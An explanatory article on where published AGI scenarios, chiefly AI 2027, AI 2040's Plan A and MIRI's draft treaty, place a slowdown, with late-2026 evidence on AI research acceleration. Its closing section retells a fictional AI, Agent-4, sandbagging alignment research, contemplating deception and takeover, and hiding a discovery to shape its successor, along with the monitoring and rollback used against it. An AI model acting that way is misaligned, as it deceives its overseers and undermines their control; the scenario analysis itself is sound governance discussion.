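# At what capability level published AGI scenarios have the leading AI project slow down

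## Capability milestones and the kinds of slowdown

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Since 2025, forecasters and policy writers have published detailed scenarios of how AI companies might build AGI and then superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In several of these scenarios, the leading company, or every company at once, stops or slows down before reaching superintelligence. Some writers put this point close to the level of today's systems, some after AI has taken over AI research, and some only once AI matches top human experts in nearly every field.

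Choosing the capability level at which to slow down involves a trade-off. A more capable AI can do more of the research that might make later systems safe, but it is harder to control while doing it.

### Predictions and recommendations

A scenario forecast is a dated, concrete story of how AI development could go. It specifies details such as what is stolen in a given month and how many chips a company owns, whereas an ordinary forecast gives a probability for one event. The best-known example is Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), which follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, through an arms race with China to two alternative endings, "race" and "slowdown". It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy, and it is explicitly not a recommendation.

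*AI 2027* is a prediction in a somewhat loose sense. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Filan asked Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, how literally readers should take the story. Lifland replied that the team tried to be right about the large matters, such as the rough dates, the extent of government involvement and whether the AIs would be misaligned (that is, would pursue goals their developers did not intend). They then filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely. He put the particular goals that the story gives its AIs at perhaps 10% or 20%. He also explained why they left in some strange events. If each month carries a 3% chance of something extraordinary, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome for each month ends up with a history in which nothing extraordinary happens. The year in the title is also a best guess. When they published,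 the writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later, and they added a note saying so in November 2025.

The slowdown ending deserves even less weight, because the writers thought the race ending was more likely. According to Lifland, they wrote the slowdown partly to see what success would look like. They also tried to make it robust, but could not find a realistic story in which things still went well if solving the safety problem took more than two or three months of delay. So OpenBrain slows down at a point where the writers could picture a real committee voting to slow with a rival a few months behind, which is not evidence that they thought it was the best point.

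The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is subtitled *Plan A* and describes what the team thinks should happen. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios's *First look* (2026) reported the release on 9 July 2026 as a prescription to slow everything down. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices by stipulation. Everyone else, including China, behaves as the team thinks they really would, and cheats when that benefits them. In their write-up of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report that the team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens.

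Plan A is a recommendation rather than a prediction, so the absence of a treaty by the end of 2029 would not refute it. A critic would have to argue that the plan would fail if governments followed it, or that stopping at another capability level would work better. But Plan A also relies on predictions about how China would respond to an offer and what work AI at top-expert level could do, and those might turn out to be false.

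### The milestones

The names for the levels come from the AI Futures Project's work. In their usual order:

1. *Superhuman coder*: an AI that does all the coding work of a leading AI company's best engineer, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.
2. *Superhuman AI researcher*: an AI that does the same for all cognitive tasks in AI research, including choosing what to study.
3. *Superintelligent AI researcher*: an AI vastly better than the best human researchers at AI research, though not necessarily at anything else.
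4. *Top-expert-dominating AI*: an AI that matches or beats top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks but is not superintelligent.
5. *Superintelligence*: an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

The superhuman AI researcher differs from the superhuman coder largely in "research taste", a sense of which questions to study and which experiments to run. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder, Agent-3, in March 2027 but keeps its human engineers. Research taste has proved hard to train because results come back slowly and there is little data to learn from.

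The team has since redefined both milestones by what a company would rather give up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the superhuman AI researcher similarly, as one for which the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A system could plausibly pass the coding test while still being worse than the best engineer at some awkward tasks, if it were far enough ahead on the rest. For placing a slowdown, the old and new definitions mark nearly the same point.

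The milestones may not arrive in the order listed. The research milestones measure depth in one field, and a superintelligent AI researcher might be a poor lawyer. Top-expert-dominating AI requires breadth across fields, so it could arrive before or after the superintelligent AI researcher.

Some writers use "superintelligence" more loosely than the definition above. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* applies the word to systems that can fully automate AI research or do all digital tasks, and Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) describes it as AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Under either usage, Plan A would have the world build superintelligence and then stay at that level, which is nearly the opposite of the plan's aim. The two levels are also close in time. On the AI Futures Project's default trajectory, which has no treaty, top-expert-dominating AI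 arrives only two months before superintelligence.

### The progress multiplier

The AI R&D progress multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic progress is with AI help than with human researchers alone. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which get more capability from the same computing power or the same capability from less. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in ten weeks as it would in fifteen without AI help.

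The multiplier counts everything, including the time that experiments take to run, so it can be far below the speed of the AIs. In March 2027, OpenBrain has a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed. Its multiplier is 4, because coding is only one of the things that limit the speed of research.

The multiplier does not include growth in computing power, the other source of AI progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit algorithms with about half of current progress, so if computing power kept growing at its old rate, a multiplier of 1.5 would speed up overall progress by about a quarter. The multiplier is a relative speed, and a very high one cannot last. *AI 2027* describes a case where human researchers would have hit hard limits after five to ten more years. With a multiplier of 100, AI researchers would hit the same limits after 18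 to 37 days.

The multiplier also does not measure progress in alignment research, the work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. A company can find out fairly quickly whether a new training method cuts costs or raises a test score, but it is harder to tell whether a model is honest or has only learned to look honest. In April 2027, when algorithmic progress is already running at four times the human rate, OpenBrain's safety team cannot tell which is true of Agent-3. A year with a model whose multiplier is 10 could therefore amount to more or less than ten years of alignment research, and the figure has to be estimated separately.

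### Four meanings of "slowdown"

*Stopping* means ending the work that makes AI more capable. Companies start no new frontier training runs and may also end research on better algorithms. They may keep running existing systems and earning money from them.

During a *hold*, the most capable AI systems in use stay at about the same level, while companies train replacements of similar ability, try out safer designs and set the AIs to work on alignment. The number of AIs can still grow enormously, and the economy can keep changing. Rodriguez and Cox describe the AIs of Plan A's hold as like humans but cheaper and faster, with a population that doubles once or twice a year. According to their summary, even freezing AI at today's capabilities would bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years.

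In a *rollback*, developers retire their most capable system and continue with a less capable one. They have reason to do this when they distrust the system they already have, as OpenBrain's overseers do in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where the warning signs include an AI that seems to be sabotaging alignment research. If OpenBrain stayed at that capability level instead, it would spend the extra time on research done by the AI it distrusts.

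Companies can also *climb more slowly*, so that capability keeps rising at a chosen rate. An international agreement may do this through a capability ceiling, an upper limit on new systems that the parties raise over time. Companies can also adopt a slower rate as their own policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. This is now called "pacing", and people do not always distinguish it from pausing. Lifland and colleagues, for example, call for companies to pause or substantially pace frontier development, with an industry-wide pause as the ideal.

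One plan can combine several kinds of slowdown. Plan A starts with a temporary stop to training, then lets capabilities rise under a limit, and then holds them constant.

### The placements and their assumptions

The published scenarios put the slowdown in four places:

- Near today's level: governments stop frontier development roughly where it stands when they act. The AI Futures Project calls this Plan S.
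- After a superhuman AI researcher, followed by a step back to a weaker system: the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.
- At top-expert-dominating AI, after a climb under a ceiling: *AI 2040*.
- At no fixed level: the leading project slows for as long as its lead over rivals, or the shock of an incident, allows.

Choosing a capability level at which to slow down assumes that systems at that level can do enough useful research, above all alignment research, to make the delay worthwhile. It also assumes that people can live with those systems throughout the delay without a disaster from loss of control, criminal misuse or theft by a rival. Research value and danger both rise with capability, and most of the disagreement is about which rises faster. Someone who would stop near today's level doubts that stronger AIs would add more help than danger. According to Plan A, AI at top-expert level would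 do an immense amount of research, and guarded data centres and constant monitoring could still contain it. Alexander says explicitly in Astral Codex Ten that the same measures would fail against a true superintelligence.

### Where real systems stood in late 2026

The companies' own reports describe AI that does a good deal of research under human direction. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic rated its Claude models as "leading" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Models that are "leading" still work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its "automated research intern" milestone, a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people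 set the priorities. OpenAI's date for the next step, a model that can itself advance the field, is March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

An outside estimate followed on 5 November, when the research nonprofit METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing staff. They found that Anthropic's models had been improving on a broad index of test scores at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative guess that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The 1.9 figure covers capability gains from all sources, so it is not a progress multiplier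 in the sense of *AI 2027*. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. If both figures are anywhere near right, most of the saved labour is not turning into faster progress, much as in OpenBrain's case.

Lorica points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles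 much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. He finds that the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* would imply. He has little comparable data from Anthropic, so his evidence and METR's mostly concern different companies.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have moved their dates much earlier. In April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update brought the team's dates forward slightly. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues reported that all of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. An AI that can replace researchers can presumably replace coders, so an automated coder would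 arrive by then too. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report, from which they derive a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had given a speed-up that large under a 4% chance by November. They have not settled why the model underestimated it. From the same evidence, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

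Lifland and colleagues place the real speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*, so November 2026 corresponds to April 2027 in the scenario, when OpenBrain already has its superhuman coder. In METR's account, Anthropic seems less advanced than that. Human researchers remain in control and use AI mostly as an assistant. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summed up METR's finding in a statement carried by ETV Bharat, saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If METR's number holds, the speed-up seems to have come before the milestone that the scenario attached to it.

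Formal thresholds do not settle the matter either. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic has promised its own account of where it stands. The newsletter writer therandomarchivist reports second-hand in *2027* that in November OpenAI classed a model called Astra 6.2 as "High" in AI self-improvement.

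The models behind Anthropic's acceleration are also unreleased. The Indian Express lists three, whose training finished between July and October 2026. A stop "near today's level" in October would therefore have started from systems that only Anthropic's staff could use, and an agreement based only on public models would have set the level too low.

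## Halting near today's level

Some writers want governments to stop frontier development before AI can do AI research on its own. People would then have to make superintelligence safe with little more help from AI than they have now. The most detailed version is a treaty drafted by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

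### Why stop before AI does the research

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability, so a government that plans to stop at the last safe moment may stop too late. They would accept a wide safety margin, even if it means losing some years of benefits from better AI, because the consequences of stopping too late could be irreversible.

They also argue that enforcement gets harder once a dangerous system exists. Until then, governments only have to prevent certain training runs, which take thousands of expensive chips. Afterwards they must also control how people use the system, wherever somebody could run a copy. Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI that can do much of the work of AI research, since it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for limits on hardware. A superhuman AI researcher would therefore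 weaken the agreement meant to contain it, which counts against the later stopping points because companies would have such a system throughout the halt.

In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares of MIRI predicts that people who work on alignment together with AIs will probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is likely to be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that people are unlikely to accept this from their AIs. He still sees some value in attempting Plan A, since it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down development.

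But the argument from unpredictability would have justified a stop at any earlier level too, and it gives no positive reason to think that today's level is safe. Support for today's level comes from experience with models already in wide use. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one commenter would ban all new models but let companies keep offering existing ones, reasoning that models the public already uses probably cannot contribute to a loss of human control. This inference is reasonable, but it covers only released models, and systems that a company has kept for its own staff have a much shorter record.

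### Plan S

*AI 2040* describes five courses the United States could take once AI dominates American politics, which it predicts will happen by the 2028 election. Plan A is the deal with China, Plan B is to sabotage Chinese projects to gain time, Plan C is to use America's lead to work on safety, Plan D is to race, and Plan S is to shut AI development down. Plan S gets only a short sketch with an ambiguous ending, but in the discussion of the announcement, one of the writers calls it a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

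In the version of Plan S that most appeals to the AI Futures Project, companies would stop raising capabilities for at least three to five years. They would then climb to top-expert level and eventually to superintelligence, much more slowly than in Plan A, which takes about five years for each stage. For the team, then, the two plans differ mainly in timing. Lifland thinks that even under a treaty that was nearly certain to last, the world should aim to build superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and covert AI projects would threaten it in the meantime. Some supporters of Plan S have no schedule and would resume only when there was a very strong consensus that training new AI was a good idea.

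The team ranks Plan S second mainly because treaties can fail. Lifland puts the chance that a slowdown deal collapses or becomes badly weakened within five years at roughly 35–40%. If a deal collapsed after three years, people would have had three years of work from steadily better AIs under Plan A, but much less useful output over the same time under Plan S.

Kokotajlo gives a second reason in the interview that 80,000 Hours published as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under Plan A, the open projects can adjust their speed to stay ahead of any secret one, but if they make no progress, a large secret project will eventually overtake them. He also wants the economic benefits of AI at top-expert level, and he thinks people could probably control AI at that level.

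But he says he might switch to advocating Plan S if it turned out to be more feasible and more stable. He also says a complete shutdown might be better than Plan A at preventing a few people from gaining too much power.

### A rule that is easy to state

Supporters of Plan S think a shutdown would be easier to achieve than Plan A because it rests on a single instruction not to train new AI until there is very strong agreement that doing so is a good idea. Plan A needs regulators who can keep deciding which new systems are safe while companies train more powerful ones. Each decision would depend on a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system will not cause a catastrophe, and nobody has yet shown how to write rules for reliably telling a good safety case from a bad one. Lifland concedes that the opening phase of Plan S is simpler and so harder to get wrong, and that Plan A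 carries more risk of a catastrophe from scaling too fast.

Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines how the judgements might go wrong. An Indian company publishes a paper about a training dataset that makes its AI smoother to use, and a lenient regulator approves it. Some academics notice that the model also seems slightly smarter, although the standard tests do not show it. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it begins talks with India, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the method. A month later, researchers report signs that the models may be becoming more inclined to scheme against their users. A busy president would then have to threaten other governments over a small change in a technical score.

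The story has no villain, and every decision in it looks reasonable at the time. The commenter guesses that such a system would slow algorithmic progress at most twofold, and that countries more willing to bend the rules would come out ahead. A ban on new training would have caught the Indian model at the start, without anyone having to decide how smart it was.

Supporters also want a long halt to break the AI companies' momentum. Plan A begins with a pause of about one year, but one supporter thinks the world would need several years to start treating the training of a new AI as dangerous work that needs special care. After one year, the companies would presumably still have their research teams and their plans for the next model, and regulators would face pressure to let them carry on.

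Supporters of a halt cite human cloning, which scientists have largely left alone, and to some extent nuclear power as precedents. These examples show that a society can leave a technology undeveloped for decades, but they are weaker evidence that rivals would do so when each expects a decisive advantage. Human cloning offered no government a military lead, and nuclear weapons, which did, spread to several more countries.

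The same commenter proposes going further, with governments destroying a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the specialised machines inside those factories. Even if the treaty then failed, the commenter estimates that rebuilding the industry and training frontier systems again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate a new one. Factories are also easier to detect than researchers' ideas. One of the scenario's writers accepts this as a variant of Plan S that might be as good as Plan A or better. He worries, though, that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world full of data centres, could matter a great deal in a world without them.

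### MIRI's draft agreement

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues shows what "do not train new AI" might mean in law. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these limits. Negotiators could change the figures, which Scher and colleagues set cautiously because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

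These limits are below the computing power used to train frontier models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released that August, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both used four or five times the limit, and neither was the strongest model of its day. Companies rarely publish these figures for their best systems, but those of late 2026 very probably took far more. People could keep using existing models, so the frontier would stay roughly where it was when the treaty took effect. Any new model would have to be trained with less computing power than near-frontier models used in 2025.

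New models trained under the limit could still be more capable than older models trained at the same scale, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. On that trend, matching DeepSeek-R1 in November 2026 would take a little over 5 × 10²³ operations, which is within the limit.

If training kept getting more efficient at the same rate after the treaty, the limits would soon stop working. Training that needed 10²⁴ operations on the day of signing would need only 10²² a little over four years later, and nobody would be monitoring runs of that size. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban both large training runs and research that advances general AI. They fear sudden jumps in efficiency more than the steady trend, because jumps may give little warning. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models,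 cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress. A method outside current machine learning might need far less computing power.

Enforcing the halt would take a great deal of work. Intelligence agencies and police would help find existing chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips. Developers could use only approved methods for medium-sized training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. These people would be monitored through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

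The argument from simplicity is stronger for the training limit than for the treaty as a whole. An inspector can count operations without judging whether a model is safe. But someone still has to decide which research contributes to superintelligence, and what qualifies for the draft's exemption for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Plan A's critics distrust similar decisions, although an unsure regulator could refuse by default.

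The draft may also be losing its usefulness. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it would suffice if governments adopted it then, but warned that AI progress could undermine it. It restricts training much more tightly than the use of finished models. They thought this was adequate only while existing models could not substantially automate AI research. If companies kept models like those that already lead some of Anthropic's research, they could use them to develop better algorithms during a halt, and the treaty would have to rely on its research ban to stop them. A treaty signed now might need the more invasive controls on use that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

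They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and they plan for a long one because leaders could still end it early. Conditions that might end it include years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under global monitoring. Leaders might also want to address unemployment or the concentration of power first.

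The agreement would have to cover nearly everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by the United States and China that did not bind other countries might gain a couple of years.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist, though there is some public support. The 2026 conference version of their paper cites a statement from late 2025 that called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, a much wider group than the technical community, but signing did not commit them to the chip inspections.

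### Building the switch first

MIRI's governance team places the treaty within a broader scenario called "Off Switch and Halt", its preferred of four possible responses to advanced AI. Governments would first build an off switch, meaning the technical equipment, laws and institutions needed to restrict dangerous AI work everywhere. They would later use it to halt frontier development together.

The scenario treats building the ability to stop as a separate step from deciding to stop. A government could support building that ability even if it doubted that superintelligence was near, since inspectors and chip records would also be useful for less drastic rules. For the same reason, the draft treaty comes with a staged version that begins with transparency and trust-building measures.

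However, the scenario does not specify the capability level at which the halt would occur. If building the switch took five years and companies did not slow down in the meantime, AI could reach the level of a superhuman AI researcher before a halt was possible. The halt would come near today's level only if governments moved fast, which is presumably why the same team argues so strongly against waiting.

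### Aguirre's stopping rule

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would limit AI by the kind of system rather than by its general level of capability. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which Scher and colleagues count among the proposals to prevent superintelligence until people are ready, takes AGI to stand for "autonomous general intelligence". He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be highly intelligent, but it works in one field and pursues no aims. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. Aguirre would let companies keep improving systems with one or two of the three properties, which he thinks could deliver most of what people want from AI.

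He backs the rule with limits on computing power. He would cap training at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and also cap how fast a system may run. Legal liability would be heaviest for systems that combine all three properties. To build one, a developer would first have to guarantee that it was safe and controllable, and raising the caps would require an international agreement. Until then, people would use AI as a tool, including for research.

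Aguirre's halt would sacrifice less than MIRI's, since much commercial AI could keep improving. But his limit is harder to apply, because autonomy depends partly on how people use a model. A system that answers a student's questions one at a time can work alone for hours once a programmer connects it to other software and tells it to keep going. A strict reading might therefore require companies to withdraw or restrict systems they use today, such as OpenAI's research intern.

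### Would the time be wasted?

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo says he is unsure whether a decade would be enough to solve alignment, and he thinks it probably would not be if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion honest, human-level AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person. If he is right, a halt that prevents anyone from building those researchers also prevents the solution.

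Scher and colleagues reply that the plan assumes what it is supposed to achieve. Early human-level systems might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. The systems would also have to be either honest already or controlled well enough that people could get good work from them anyway, and Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely on their face. They argue that nobody should bet on future models adding enough to alignment research, regardless of how much current models add, which is disputed. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher also compares the treaty with plans for American companies to race ahead of China, which he says leave only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems.

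Some supporters of a halt say people could spend the time on theoretical alignment research of the kind done at MIRI and by independent researchers such as John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that large amounts of computing power are useless for this work and will remain so for decades, so a halt would slow the AI companies without slowing the theorists. However, Scher and colleagues describe the alignment field as immature and say it has made little progress. They take that as a reason to allow more time, but it is also some evidence that time alone may not be enough.

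The case for better institutions depends less on a theoretical breakthrough. Scher and colleagues argue that even if somebody solved alignment quickly, governments would still want years to prepare for mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Other supporters hope to shift the burden of proof onto developers and improve how the public settles disputed facts. One of them points out that Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts, did not need language models. People could build more tools like it during a halt. The commenter who would dismantle the chip industry relies on slower progress, arguing that restarting AI would be much safer if the United States and China were as friendly in 2126 as France and Germany are now.

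Some supporters of a halt would use the time to make people more intelligent, by developing gene editing or possibly devices that connect the brain to a computer. They would leave the decision about superintelligence to those more capable people. A commenter who favours this compares building superintelligence now to making an irreversible life decision while drunk. The commenter also argues that if people were much less intelligent, they might never notice the danger, so much more intelligent people might see options that nobody has thought of.

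One *AI 2040* author objects that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI are already highly intelligent and are racing, and that enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. He also thinks a rise in intelligence large enough to change the whole population would take at least 40 years, because the public would first have to see one generation grow up healthy.

Gene editing may not produce smarter alignment researchers before a halt ends. A researcher who had argued that editing adults' genes could raise their intelligence now calls that argument very overoptimistic and expects adult editing to need big breakthroughs. He thinks editing embryos is quite likely to work within the next couple of decades. The first children would then need about two decades to grow up, so they could not begin work on alignment until the 2050s or 2060s, long after the three-to-five-year halt in Plan S.

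## Stopping after a superhuman AI researcher and going back a step

MIRI's treaty would stop companies before AI could take over AI research. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain stops well after that point. When a committee votes to slow down in October 2027, the company has had a superhuman coder for about seven months and an AI that is better than any human at AI research for about a month. OpenBrain retires that AI, restarts an older one and builds a weaker replacement whose reasoning people can read.

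Short accounts of the ending can hide this. Lifland told Filan that the company slows down a bit and moves to a safer way of developing AI. Someone who heard only that might assume that OpenBrain pauses once AI can do its coding. In the full story, its systems are Agent-3, then Agent-4, and after the vote Safer-1, Safer-2 and Safer-3:

| Date | Leading system | Progress multiplier | Stage of the story |
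|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Superhuman coder, no pause |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Most human staff can no longer contribute |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | Officials discuss a treaty but prefer to extend the lead |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Superhuman AI researcher, first warning signs |
| October 2027 | Agent-4, then Safer-1 | 70, then 20 | Vote, shutdown, replacement |
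| January 2028 | Safer-2 | about 70 | Back to Agent-4's level of October |
| February 2028 | Safer-3 | 200 | Better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task |

### Why nobody stops at the superhuman coder

OpenBrain uses its superhuman coder, Agent-3, to reach the next milestone by having it produce training exercises for the skills it still lacks, such as choosing experiments and coordinating large projects. When the safety team cannot tell in April whether Agent-3 is honest, people at the company generally think that current methods seem to work and that anyone who disagrees has to prove it. By June, OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month. Research would still slow by half without any people, but only the best human researchers add much.

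Much of the hurry comes from competition. In February, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the system before Agent-3. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. China has gathered its best researchers into one project under DeepCent, a fictional company. By August, DeepCent has a multiplier of 10 and is two months behind OpenBrain. American competitors are further behind. In July they ask the government to slow OpenBrain down with regulation, but OpenBrain already has the president's support.

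Officials consider stopping. In August, American diplomats think about what an AI arms control treaty might look like and how they could verify one. But the government mostly prefers to increase America's lead, and China's overtures lead to no agreement. The government and OpenBrain also agree on an emergency shutdown system for any data centre where something suspicious happens. A shutdown therefore depends on someone noticing a problem, and nobody names a capability level at which work should stop.

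Agent-4 arrives in September, although a summary in the appendices dates the superhuman AI researcher to August. A single copy working at human speed is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. They raise the multiplier only to about 50, because they can design far more experiments than the company has the computing power to run.

*AI 2027* calls its later multipliers highly uncertain. It also says that the climb from AI that does most of an engineer's job to AI that outperforms people at everything could plausibly go about five times faster or slower than in the story. Lifland later told Filan that the forecasting model behind the dates had mistakenly assumed that doubling the speed of research would double the rate of software progress, without allowing for the easy discoveries running out. The dates could therefore be wrong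 even if the multipliers are right.

### The warning signs and the vote

In September, Agent-3, which OpenBrain uses to check Agent-4, finds signs that Agent-4 is deliberately underperforming on some alignment research. Monitoring tools also suggest that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The evidence is inconclusive because the tools have often raised false alarms and odd results are common in AI research. But the suspicion is correct, and Agent-4 plans to design its successor to serve its own aims instead of the company's.

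By this time Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain's daily work, including its cybersecurity. The safety team wants to stop using it until they know more, bring back Agent-3 and have it design a system people can understand, even if that system is less capable. The eventual slowdown follows this proposal closely. In September, though, with only circumstantial evidence and a rival two months behind, company leaders do not act on the proposal.

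In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House also worries that a private company is becoming too powerful, and it sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The safety researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive, and that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government attacked the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive suggests extra safety training and closer monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed.

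The committee votes 6–4 to slow down, responding to public pressure and to the fear that this particular system is working against them. The slowdown comes at the superhuman AI researcher because that is when evidence of this appears. AI 2027 describes Agent-3 as misaligned too, since it was honest only about things its training could check, but it wasn't plotting against anyone and so didn't alarm the company as much. A company that waits for signs of a plot before slowing down will already have built a dangerous AI capable of plotting.

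### Going back to a weaker system

OpenBrain does not shut Agent-4 down immediately because the people who wanted to continue still have influence. It first locks the shared memory that half a million copies have been using to exchange information. The copies now have to write to each other in English, so weaker models can read every message and look for lies. The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers to join the only ten or so people on the project with real experience of the problem.

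The enlarged team questions older saved versions of Agent-4 separately, and the versions contradict one another. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 has made a major advance in understanding how AI models work inside and has hidden it so it could shape its successor. This convinces the leadership, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and restarts Agent-3 and other older models to continue the work.

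The next system, Safer-1, builds on the initial training OpenBrain used for Agent-2. Its designers make it reason in written English, as the AIs of 2025 did, and avoid training it to make those thoughts look good. As a result, Safer-1 is much less capable than Agent-4. Its multiplier of 20 is a little below Agent-3's in August, so OpenBrain has returned to a point between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher. That is still far above OpenBrain's multiplier of 4 in March.

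OpenBrain still uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, because research now moves too fast for people to keep up on their own and the team thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control. Safer-1 is also misaligned, since its training still rewards much the same behaviour. But it is an improvement, because people can follow its reasoning and would quickly notice any serious plotting.

Researchers then use Safer-1 as a test bed. They train many models, read their thoughts to see which goals each has learned, and change the training accordingly. They might also raise the share of computing power used for alignment training from 1% to 40%. AIs do most of the thinking and all of the coding, and AI 2027 estimates that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work without them. People still read the experiment reports and argue about them, because they do not fully trust the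 AIs.

The result, in January 2028, is Safer-2, which is aligned and whose reasoning people can read. It is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so OpenBrain's best system is no more capable than it was three months earlier. Safer-3 follows in February, with a design that resembles Agent-4's. People can no longer read its reasoning directly, but Safer-2 can, so the researchers rely on Safer-2 to check it. They plan to keep using each system to oversee the next.

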